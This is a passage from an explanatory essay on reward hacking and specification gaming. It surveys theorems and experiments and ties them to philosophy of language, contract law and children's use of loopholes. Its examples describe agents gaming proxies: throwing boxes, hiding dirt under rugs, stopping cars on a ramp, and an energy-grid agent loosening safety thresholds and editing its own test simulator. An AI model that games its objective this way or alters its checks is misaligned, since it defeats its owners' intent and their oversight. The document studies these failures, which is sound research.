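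The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. This fails with a robot that might do anything that raises its score, because it could give up a lot of care for a tiny gain in speed. The only safe option is to switch such a robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an attribute the proxy omits only as much as it must to increase one the proxy includes.

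The person then tells the robot to improve whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of resource. With one unit of speed and nine of care, a little extra speed is worth nine times as much as a little extra care, so she asks for speed. She stops the robot when speed and care are equal. The guarantee covers only states near the current one, so the robot must not change the world faster than she can react. It also must not interfere with her ability to change its objective.

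Either remedy guarantees an improvement, and the two together guarantee the best possible state. When they are combined, the proxy at each step includes only the attributes where extra resources are worth the most and the least, and the robot holds all the others constant. This proof also requires diminishing returns, specifically a concave utility function and a convex resource limit.

### Rewards that rank policies in opposite orders

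Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the resource limit and consider any two reward functions. They call a pair *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. In symbols, the set must contain policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

where *J*₁(π) is the total that policy π earns on average under the first reward, and *J*₂(π) is its total under the second.

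In the box example, the owner's original score and the true value form such a pair if the true value is the score after the breakage charge. Switching from carrying all ten boxes to throwing them raises the original score from 7.0 to 9.5 but lowers the true value from 7.0 to 5.5. The repaired score is also hackable if the owner wants the robot to stay on its feet. Switching from throwing the six sturdy boxes to toppling over with them raises that score from 8.5 to 8.6.

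Some omissions are harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If she rewards it only for the attic and bedroom, a choice of rooms that scores higher than another is never worth less to her. If she rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the other two are worth twice as much. Roughly, leaving out details is safe when the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains.

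Even the harmless omission becomes hackable if the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin each day to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else. On average, it scores 0.5 on the attic-and-bedroom reward and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities. They prove that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, only two sorts of reward pair are unhackable over this set. Either the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, or at least one is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem again in a way that is easier to picture. A policy's probabilities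 can shift slightly in any direction. Unless both rewards rise fastest in the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other.

Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help a designer avoid hacking, because both sets still leave room for small shifts in every direction. If the set of policies is finite, though, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the minor correction that the policies must not all lie on a single line when one plots how often each takes each action in each state. Even then, the designer's own proxy may be hackable, as it is in the box example, which has only five plans.

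The same paper extends the result from rewards to a robot's model of its surroundings. An inaccurate model will rank some pair of policies wrongly, much as Sims's simulator overrated creatures that twitched. Here, tolerating small errors helps. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the model's predictions are off by at most 1%. If the designer accepts misrankings of up to 1 point, the robot can safely plan about 11 steps ahead. With predictions a hundred times as accurate, it can safely plan about 101 steps ahead.

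Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition counts tiny reversals and ones that no search would ever find. A dishwashing robot's score is hackable because solving climate change would earn nothing, but the robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly points out that knowing that a proxy is hackable isn't enough to tell whether optimising it produces a beneficial or harmful policy.

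*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition closer to what an owner would worry about. It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if the policy with the highest proxy score earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. If the reference policy is to carry all ten boxes, toppling with all of them counts as hacking, since it is worth 5.8 instead of 7.0. Carrying four boxes and throwing six in an empty room doesn't count, because it improves on the reference.

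### Stronger agents and sudden shifts

If optimisers sacrifice what the objective omits, stronger optimisers should sacrifice more of it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient. They enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting, and measured both the proxy and a true reward that the agents never received.

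| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change sudden? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
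| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting in place of the game's score | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. In the clearest example, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average because the many cars already on the motorway went faster, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

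The results are consistent with the idea that leaving care out of an objective is worse than underweighting it. The true reward fell in four of the five cases where the proxy omitted or replaced something that mattered, but in only one of the four where it underweighted something. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and underweighting smoothness did eventually lower the true reward when Pan and colleagues trained Riverraid agents for longer instead of enlarging them.

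Two of the five failures also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the danger was visible. The larger insulin agents lowered the patient's health risk but made treatment more expensive by using more insulin, which a well-insured patient might accept.

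The proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases, but this didn't prevent hacking, and the true reward still fell in some of them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) offers an explanation for systems whose evaluator learned from data. Early in training, a high score usually reflects real quality, but strong optimisation then leads to outputs of a kind that was rare in the evaluator's training data.

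*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows the same separation in a legal-reasoning language model. The model's training score depended on surface features of its answers and included no penalty for declining to commit. The paper proves that non-committal answers are the best policy under any such score. On 84 held-out examples, the score rose with training but correctness did not. The experiment was small, but its result matched a prediction derived from the missing penalty.

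### How far to push a proxy

If a proxy helps at first and harms later, a designer could stop optimising it before the harm begins. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as a proxy is optimised more strongly. The even split between speed and care is one such turning point. The theorem doesn't specify how sharp the turn is, and it was very sharp in Pan and colleagues' traffic experiments.

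To find the turning point without seeing the true reward, a designer must know something about how wrong the proxy could be. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, represent rewards as arrows and suppose the designer knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, though in practice she would have to guess it. A change of policy is safe if the proxy gains enough for the size of the change. With a largest angle of 30 degrees, the gain per unit of change must be at least half the greatest rate possible. Along the steepest path this rate never rises, so the designer can stop the first time it falls below the required level.

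Marklund and colleagues state in their Goldilocks' Law that, under a mild condition, even a designer who can convey very little about her goal can get better results than an untrained agent would produce, if she uses a suitable proxy and limits optimisation. But they argue that a safe proxy for a very capable agent with a fixed objective would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information. They imagine an agent that maintains software for an energy grid and loses points for outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It also edits the simulator that is supposed to test its code.

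Marklund and colleagues' bound on the information multiplies two factors. One grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and the other grows as each outcome becomes less likely to be attainable. The size of the bound depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose true value runs from −1 to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising a random goal yields at most 0.01 by their measure, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than the text of a typical novel. They reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a safe plan might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption only for clusters of outcomes that all have the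 same value.

### Limited effort and later correction

An engineer could fairly object that nobody would build the robot these theorems describe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot optimises an uncorrected proxy indefinitely, whereas real training stops and an owner who finds four broken boxes changes the score. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only objectives fixed in advance, and that a designer can usually patch a particular failure once she has identified it.

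An agent can neglect what its objective leaves out even without unlimited optimisation. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an agent that has a fixed budget of effort and partly shares the owner's goals. They prove that it puts less effort than it should into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, as long as the evaluation has any influence on it. They build on 1991 work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure.

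The shortfall can be modest, though. With square roots and ten units of effort, suppose the agent gives care half the weight that the owner does. It then puts 8 units into speed and 2 into care, and the value is 4.24 instead of 4.47, a loss of about 5%. If it gives care a tenth of the proper weight, it puts 9.9 units into speed and the value drops to 3.46. Wang and Huang call the distortion "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but their proof allows the distortion to be too small to matter. They also note that effort on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

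They expect the problem to grow as agents gain tools, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If each tool and each pair adds one quality to check, 10 tools add 55 qualities and 100 tools add 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

Wang and Huang are less convincing when they argue that a single overall score can cover only one quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single number can rank outcomes perfectly for a given task, and that hacking also requires an optimiser that can exploit the score's errors. The owner's true value, ln *x* + ln *y*, is a single number, and a robot that maximised it would divide its effort evenly.

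Correction answers the theorems better than limited effort does, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own proofs support it. With correction, an omission need not lead to unlimited loss. But correction works only if someone notices the harm in time, and the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues found give little warning. They tested three simple detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 88.9%, on a traffic task, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

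## How people understand instructions that leave conditions unstated

Owners seldom have to correct a human mover for throwing boxes. Someone who hires a man to move ten boxes from A to B quickly does not expect the crockery in four of them to arrive broken, although her instruction was no more complete than the robot's score. The mover supplies the missing conditions himself. If he could write them all down, she could solve the robot's problem by adding them to its score.

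### Why the list has no natural end

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, met this difficulty in the 1970s when he tried to describe everyday actions in formal logic. Suppose a program has to work out whether someone can cross a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Anyone can then think of another requirement, such as a sound hull. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*. A real action has endless preconditions, so no rule can state them all. In another of his examples, a car won't start if somebody has stuffed a potato up its exhaust pipe, but drivers don't check for this before they turn the key.

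McCarthy's remedy was a method he named circumscription, which lets a program jump to conclusions in a disciplined way. In the web edition of a 1980 paper, McCarthy (1996) describes these conclusions as conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones. A program might act on such a conjecture immediately or first look for more facts that could change the plan.

People make the same conjecture when they solve puzzles. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of that paper, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking upstream and using a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but the solver points out that it doesn't exclude one either. If someone rules out the bridge, he suggests a helicopter. Most people would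 find him exasperating. An optimiser would use the bridge if its simulator contained one, much as the arm in FetchPush moved the table.

The related *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, concerns what an action doesn't change. Ten boxes, each with a position and a condition (intact or broken), can be described by 20 facts. Carrying one box changes only one of them. A program using strict logic can't assume that the other 19 stay the same, so a programmer who writes out every non-effect needs 19 statements for each box, or 190 for all ten. Logicians have since found much shorter ways to state non-effects, mostly by assuming that nothing changes unless a listed action changes it.

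That assumption helps with prediction, but it doesn't stop the robot from breaking the crockery. If the programmer forgot to write that throwing breaks fragile things, the program will predict that thrown boxes arrive intact. If she remembered, it will predict the breakage correctly but may still throw the boxes, because no rule forbids it. The qualification problem has the same limit because it is about whether an action will work, and throwing does work in the sense that the boxes reach B. The owner would also have to list the ways of succeeding that she would reject, and there is little reason to expect that list to be shorter than the list of things that could make an action fail.

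### What it takes to carry things in a box

Davis (2008), in *How Does a Box Work?*, tried to write out the conditions for a task very close to the box example. He analysed a plan to load some objects one by one into an open box and then carry the box from one table to another. He wanted conditions under which a program could conclude that the plan would succeed, without knowing the exact shapes of the objects or the path of the box.

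He began with six conditions that seemed obviously necessary or useful. The box and its cargo must start out stable on the first table. The cargo must fit in the box in some arrangement. The box must be able to stand on the second table. There must be room to load the box and room to carry it upright, and nothing else may enter either space. Nothing may reach into the box on the way.

Davis then found eight classes of failure that could still occur, ranging from ordinary moving mishaps to more absurd ones.

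| What can still go wrong | How Davis excludes it |
| --- | --- |
| An object is stuck to the table, or lifting it springs a trap | Objects start apart from one another, with clear space above them, and come up without touching anything |
| Objects bounce or slosh out | They cannot roll, they grip well and they hardly bounce |
| Early objects block later ones | The box is much larger than the cargo, and the agent fills it from low positions upwards |
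| The box tilts until something falls out | The tilt stays below a limit that depends on the sizes of the box and the objects |
| The box falls over during loading | Its inside stays above the area where it touches the table, and a default rule covers the rare remaining cases |
| One object catapults another out of the box | A default rule |

The remedies are exact and often wasteful. If *d* is the largest diameter of any object, and the box has a clear rectangular space of length *l*, width *w* and height *h*, then the agent can certainly load

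⌊*l*/2*d*⌋ × ⌊*w*/2*d*⌋ × ⌊*h*/2*d*⌋

objects, where the brackets mean rounding down. With objects 10 cm across and a space of 100 by 60 by 40 cm, that comes to 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. A grid of 10 cm cells would have 240 places, and Davis accepts that his rule generally overestimates the space needed by a factor of eight. For tilting, let *D* be the smallest height from an object's centre of mass to the top of the box, *H* the greatest horizontal distance from a point inside the box to a point in its opening, and *F* the object's diameter. The object stays in during a single tilt of angle φ if

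*D* cos φ > *H* sin φ + *F*.

With *D* at 30 cm, *H* at 50 cm and *F* at 10 cm, the carrier can lean the box by up to about 21 degrees. Most movers would have a fair sense of when to stop without knowing this formula.

Davis needed the rule about low positions to prevent behavior much like that in the recorded cases. If the plan let the agent put objects anywhere they fit, a perverse and ingenious agent could use the first few to build a dome just below the top of the box, blocking the rest. A proof that the plan works has to cover every way of carrying it out, including those that follow "the letter but not the spirit of what we had in mind".

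Davis found the catapult harder to rule out. An object resting on one end of a lever will fly out if something heavy drops on the other end. He guessed that this had never surprised anyone packing a box, though one of his reviewers disagreed. He couldn't declare it impossible, because anyone can arrange it with a few household objects, and he couldn't exclude it by shape without banning everything long and thin. He couldn't call it improbable either, because the probability becomes 1 once the agent sets up a catapult on purpose. So he adopted a default rule, which is an assumption that a program makes unless it has reason to think otherwise. The rule is that objects piled in a box don't move upwards relative to it. A second default rule is that the box stays put while the agent loads it.

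These defaults depend on what the agent is trying to do. Davis concedes that among seven-year-olds who had just discovered catapults, it might be reasonable to assume that any plan that could fire a catapult will do so. He distinguishes two claims. The first is that loading objects at random rarely fires a catapult, and the second is that people loading a box rarely decide to build one. His theory needs only the first, but an owner who does not mention catapults in her instructions relies on both. A robot that searches for the fastest way to empty a table is not loading at random, and a thorough search would find catapulting if it saved time.

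The finished theory uses 36 numbered axioms to define the problem and another 22 to define the plan, plus general axioms about space, time and motion. Davis thinks most of this complexity comes from the subject itself, and that people know nearly all of it in some form. These axioms still leave out both conditions that the box robot violated. Davis treats all objects as perfectly rigid, so nothing can break. His agent has no body and moves one object at a time by a sort of telekinesis, so it can't fall over. The plan succeeds when every object is above the second table. Davis had also hoped to include unloading, but the conditions for it raised difficult new problems.

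The definition of a correct plan also has a loophole, which Davis himself points out. A plan counts as correct if it succeeds whenever nothing from outside interferes. If the plan tells the agent to cause interference, that condition is never met, so the plan counts as correct even if it moves nothing. Davis wrote that he had found no adequate solution, although the flaw doesn't affect his proof about the box.

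### What hearers add to a sentence

The philosopher John Searle argued that the problem is more basic than the length of the list of unstated conditions. In *Literal Meaning* (1978), he imagines ordering a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard but not much relish. The waiter brings it encased in a cubic yard of plastic so hard that only a jackhammer would open it. Or the hamburger is a mile wide, and the restaurant delivers it by smashing through a wall and pushing in the edge. He did not explicitly exclude either when he ordered. Searle is still inclined to say that nobody has obeyed his order, even though he was speaking literally.

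He concludes that a sentence determines what counts as obeying it only given certain background assumptions, such as that people order food to eat it. The speaker can't include all these assumptions in the sentence, because they have no definite number and each sentence that states one depends on further assumptions for its own meaning. If the owner adds "don't break the contents", the mover still has to know that a snapped biscuit matters less than a snapped violin bow.

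Some philosophers reject this, including Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, whose *Insensitive Semantics* (2005) defends a minimal literal meaning that most sentences keep in every context. On such a view, the waiter might have done what the words strictly required. Both camps can agree that the customer didn't get what he wanted. But if Searle is right, there may be no bare literal reading for the mover to satisfy, which complicates the idea of gaming an instruction in ordinary words. A reward function doesn't raise this problem, because the computer calculates the number of boxes at B from their coordinates, and the result is the same whatever anyone assumes about crockery.

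Searle explains why words need a background, and the philosopher Paul Grice explained how a hearer gets from the words to what the speaker meant. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), a man standing beside his car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The driver takes this to mean that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, though the passer-by said neither. He can reason as follows:

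1. The passer-by is presumably trying to help.
2. The remark would be no help if she thought the garage was closed.
3. She has done nothing to stop him from drawing this conclusion, and she can see that he will draw it.
4. So she means him to believe that the garage is open.

Grice called such an unspoken message an *implicature*. It depends on a shared expectation that speakers will be truthful, relevant and clear, and will give as much information as the occasion calls for. *Children's and Adults' Sensitivity to Gricean Maxims* gives the example of someone who says that Leo drew a dog in his notebook. Listeners normally conclude that Leo drew nothing else, since a cooperative speaker would have mentioned any other drawings. Researchers disagree about how early children can do this. *Understanding violations of Gricean maxims in preschoolers and adults* reports that some studies found that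 children could explain breaches of these expectations only after starting school, while others found some understanding in younger children.

The expectation about quantity also explains why people leave obvious conditions unstated. Stating a condition suggests that it wasn't obvious. If the owner told her mover not to throw the boxes, he might wonder whether a previous mover had thrown them. Leaving out such conditions is therefore not careless when instructing a person, but it is a mistake when defining a robot's score.

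Grice's account doesn't cover everything the mover knows. An implicature is something the speaker means the hearer to recognise, and the owner can't have meant "don't topple over with the boxes on top of you" if she never thought of it. The mover stays on his feet because of what Searle called the background. He can also predict how she would react to a plan she has never considered.

### How courts fill the gaps

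In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare a faulty reward function to an incomplete contract. Economists say contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting costs money, and there is no point in writing down a condition that no court could check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use Amodei and colleagues' vase example to argue that a human worker paid only for moving boxes would walk round the vase. His written contract doesn't mention the vase, but custom and law add many more terms, and he can expect to suffer for ignoring them.

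The law supplies some of these unstated terms. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted with variations, a seller who has agreed no delivery date must deliver within a reasonable time. The word "reasonable" also leaves its conditions unstated, but the rule works because a judge or jury can look at what happened and apply background knowledge that the drafters couldn't write down. A reward function has no judge or jury to interpret it, and a robot in training may act on a gap in it thousands of times before anyone looks.

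Agency law comes closer to the mover's case because it governs people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) begins with two definitions of an agent. A standard AI textbook defines a rational agent as one that picks the action it expects to maximise its performance measure. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American law, defines an agent as someone who acts on another person's behalf and subject to that person's control. It also bases an agent's authority on what he reasonably understands the other person to want, given her words, her objectives and the circumstances. Under that rule, a mover could not justify throwing boxes by saying that nobody had forbidden it.

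The law requires human agents to do more than understand what their clients want. They must also be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, because an agent who knows exactly what his client wants may still prefer to enrich himself. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no counterpart to these duties, and they argue that developers should add them to the values they train into AI agents. They don't propose treating software as a human employee, because they think incentives and penalties suit people, whereas developers can limit a program directly through the interfaces it uses to reach other systems.

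### Children who choose the literal reading

A mother tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she gets back, and returns to find all the toys in a heap on the bed. In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) use this story to introduce what seems to have been the first systematic research on children's use of loopholes. They think a child looks for a loophole when she doesn't want to obey but the consequences of refusing would be too serious.

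Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. According to the parents, 45% of the children were currently exploiting loopholes and another 15% had done so in the past. One child, told to do some reading, read one sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to the other couch. The behaviour began at an average age of 5.6, peaked at 7.4 and tapered off at 9.3. While it lasted, it happened every few days to every few weeks. The ages depend on parents' memories and on their ability to tell mischief from confusion. Some parents reported loopholes at age two, which the researchers think were probably honest misunderstandings.

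Fifty-five adults then judged nine short stories each. In every story a parent made a request, and the child complied, refused or found a loophole. The adults rated the consequences from 0 to 3. Compared with refusal, they expected a loophole to get the child into less trouble (by 0.65 points), upset the parent less (by 0.68) and be funnier to the parent (by 0.77).

In a pilot study, 20 children aged 4 to 10 judged similar stories over video calls. The younger half rated loopholes 0.61 points less troublesome than refusal, and the older half 1.16 points less. Some of the older children could explain the loophole. One said the girl in the story was doing "what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant".

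A sample of twenty children is very small, but later work supports the main findings. *Learning Loopholes*, which reports four studies with 733 participants, also puts the start of the behaviour at about 5 or 6. Children aged 5 to 10 predicted that other children would be more likely to use loopholes when their goals conflicted with the parent's, and they got better with age at inventing loopholes themselves. BOLD, a website on child development, describes an experiment in which 50 children aged 5 to 9 tried to invent loopholes, and the older ones produced more. It is less clear exactly when children begin to distinguish loopholes from refusal. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'* reports that children of five to eight did so but four-year-olds did not.

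A loophole does not always work as an excuse. In *Skirting the Sacred*, a study of 360 people, participants judged a child's use of a loophole about as harshly as refusal when the child was dodging a moral obligation. Bridgers and colleagues give the example of a boy who is told to stop hitting his sister and kicks her instead. They also cite research showing that, between the ages of four and ten, children became more lenient towards people who broke the letter of a rule but kept to its spirit.

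Bridgers and colleagues propose a model of how listeners find loopholes. A listener first works out what the speaker probably means. If acting on that meaning would be too burdensome, she reconsiders the other possible meanings and weights each one by how useful it would be to her. Suppose a mover is 98% sure that "get these boxes to B" means carrying them with care, and gives a 2% chance to the reading that allows any method. If the careless reading is 100 times as useful to him because he wants to catch a train, its weight is 0.02 × 100 = 2, against 0.98 for the careful one. He throws the boxes, even though he had little doubt about what the speaker wanted. The model had not been tested when it was published, but it shows how a listener can first understand an instruction correctly and then do the wrong thing.

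### Whether understanding a wish is enough

The children's behaviour bears on a long dispute about advanced AI. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that stories about disastrously literal machines are incoherent because they require a system clever enough to overpower humanity yet stupid enough to wreck the world through an elementary misunderstanding. In his view, intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and balancing one goal against another. He adds that engineers test machines before putting them in charge of anything.

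Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, makes a more detailed case in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to an imagined AI that is supposed to make people happy and does so by forcibly drugging them. Loosemore argues that this AI would know that its designers did not intend this and that people were begging it to stop, which would be overwhelming evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. An AI that ignored so much evidence would, he argues, make similar mistakes everywhere else, and so would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

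The opposing position goes back to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that repeatedly resets time until a specified result occurs. Its user, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws her body clear. The user could also have asked for her to be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries, and the same problem would arise for everything else he values about her. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless the thing granting it already shares the wisher's standards for judging outcomes.

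The pump has no mind, so the story can't show that an intelligent machine would misunderstand anyone. Yudkowsky said this himself in a note he added in 2024. He was arguing that human values contain a great deal of information, and that all of it has to be in a machine's goals, no matter how well the machine can predict what people want.

Rob Bensinger argues in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) that a superintelligent system may understand its makers' wishes perfectly, but will act on that knowledge only if its existing goals give it a reason to. Telling it to do what its makers mean doesn't solve this, because they must first build a system that is motivated to follow that instruction. They also have to do so while the system is still too limited to work out what they meant.

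Pinker and Loosemore are right only if a system's understanding of what people mean governs what it does. Pinker treats understanding what people mean and acting on it as a single ability. Loosemore's argument requires that ignoring people's wishes be an error that would also spoil the system's reasoning about everything else. The box robot suggests it might not be, because "the owner would hate this" and "this plan scores 9.8" are both true, and the robot can believe both without contradicting itself. Loosemore's argument is stronger for a machine whose goal is to do what the owner wants, but whether developers can reliably give a machine that goal is disputed.

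Bensinger and Yudkowsky's argument requires that a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it, and that connecting the two is hard. Children who heap their toys on the bed are good evidence that understanding and motivation can separate in humans, but weaker evidence about machines, because a child has wishes of her own that conflict with her mother's. Bridgers and colleagues wrote in 2021 that machines of the time did not misunderstand people on purpose. The creatures that Karl Sims evolved for speed don't settle the matter either, because they understood nothing.

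The more contested question now is whether the connection is hard to make. Matthew Barnett pointed out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 could already judge fairly well whether people would approve of an outcome. If a model can give such judgements on request, developers can use them as the objective instead of writing out human values by hand. This argument is stronger than Pinker's because it doesn't rely on a system that understands what people want also caring about it. However, it assumes that the judgements stay accurate when an optimiser searches for whatever scores well on them. That assumption failed for the reward model used to train a robot arm, which learned to open the wrong drawer.

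Language models can now face the same conflict of goals that the children did. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reports that when a developer's instructions conflicted with a user's ambiguous request, models chose the reading that suited the developer, for example by taking "some" to mean one.

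## Experiments with constraints written by designers

Engineers can write the missing conditions into a machine's objective rather than relying on the machine to infer what people mean. Most robotics teams specify these conditions one at a time. Some researchers have instead looked for a general rule against unwanted change, so that nobody has to list them.

### Prices and limits

A designer can write a constraint as a penalty or as a limit. The owner's deduction for each broken box is a penalty, so the robot will break boxes whenever doing so gains more points than it loses, as happened at any penalty below 0.3 points. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that suitable penalties can be difficult to find and do not strictly guarantee compliance.

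A limit removes plans from consideration, so the owner doesn't have to decide how many seconds a broken box is worth. If she allows no breakages, only three of the five plans remain. The best, which scores 8.6 points, is to carry the four fragile boxes and move the other six by falling over.

The standard mathematical form of a limit is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained kind adds a cost. In the definition that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, the aim is to find the policy π that will

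maximise *J*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*,

where *J*(π) and *C*(π) are the total reward and total cost that the policy produces on average, and *d* is the limit. Programs usually solve this by turning the limit back into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, and searching for the right price during training:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [*J*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*)].

Suppose the owner sets the limit on broken boxes at zero, and the penalty per broken box starts at zero and rises after each round by 0.05 for every box broken in that round. In the first round the robot topples with all the boxes and breaks four, so the penalty rises to 0.2. That plan still scores highest, at 9.0, so the robot repeats it and the penalty rises to 0.4. The plan now scores 8.2, so the robot switches to one that scores 8.6 and breaks nothing, and the penalty stops rising. *Constrained Reinforcement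 Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that, with unlimited data, this kind of search finds the best policy within the limit. The robot broke eight boxes during the search, so the owner would do well to run it in a simulator.

The limit applies to the average, not to each run. If the owner allows an average of one broken box per run, the best policy is to fall over with all the boxes in a random quarter of the runs, breaking four each time. That averages 8.9 points, compared with 8.6 for breaking nothing. A limit of zero rules this out, because no run can break fewer than zero boxes to offset a run that breaks some.

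### A cleaning robot that hid the dirt

Amodei and colleagues imagined an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an absence of mess, so it covers the mess with something it can't see through. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small version of this task and trained an agent on it with and without a written penalty.

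The world is a grid of 25 squares, with dirt on four of them and a bin on another. The agent can move, vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time, empty it into the bin, or lay a rug over dirt. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty. It ignores the bin's square, so the count starts at 20 and can reach 24. Osei's true reward is the number of units that reach the bin. The agent can therefore raise the sensor count without increasing the true reward, either by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it.

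Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and scored 24.0 on the sensor with no deliveries. The other actually cleaned, scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units on average. The sensor scores are nearly the same, and covering dirt takes less work.

Osei then trained a small neural network on the sensor's count for 500 attempts of 40 steps each, and it learned to cover dirt and deliver nothing. To fix this, Osei trained a second agent for 800 attempts, deducting 2 points each time it covered dirt and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt when the attempt ended. Osei calls this constrained reinforcement learning, though the deductions are a fixed penalty rather than a limit on the behavior.

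| After training | Sensor only | Sensor and cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final sensor count (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Times the agent covered dirt | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

Osei also proved that, in this world, the rise in the sensor count always equals the true reward plus the cost:

proxy = true + cost.

The proof follows each unit of dirt to the end of the attempt:

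- Covered dirt adds 1 to the sensor count and 1 to the cost.
- Delivered dirt adds 1 to the sensor count when the agent picks it up, and 1 to the true reward when it reaches the bin.
- Dirt that the agent picks up and keeps adds 1 to the sensor count and 1 to the cost.
- Untouched dirt adds nothing to any of them.

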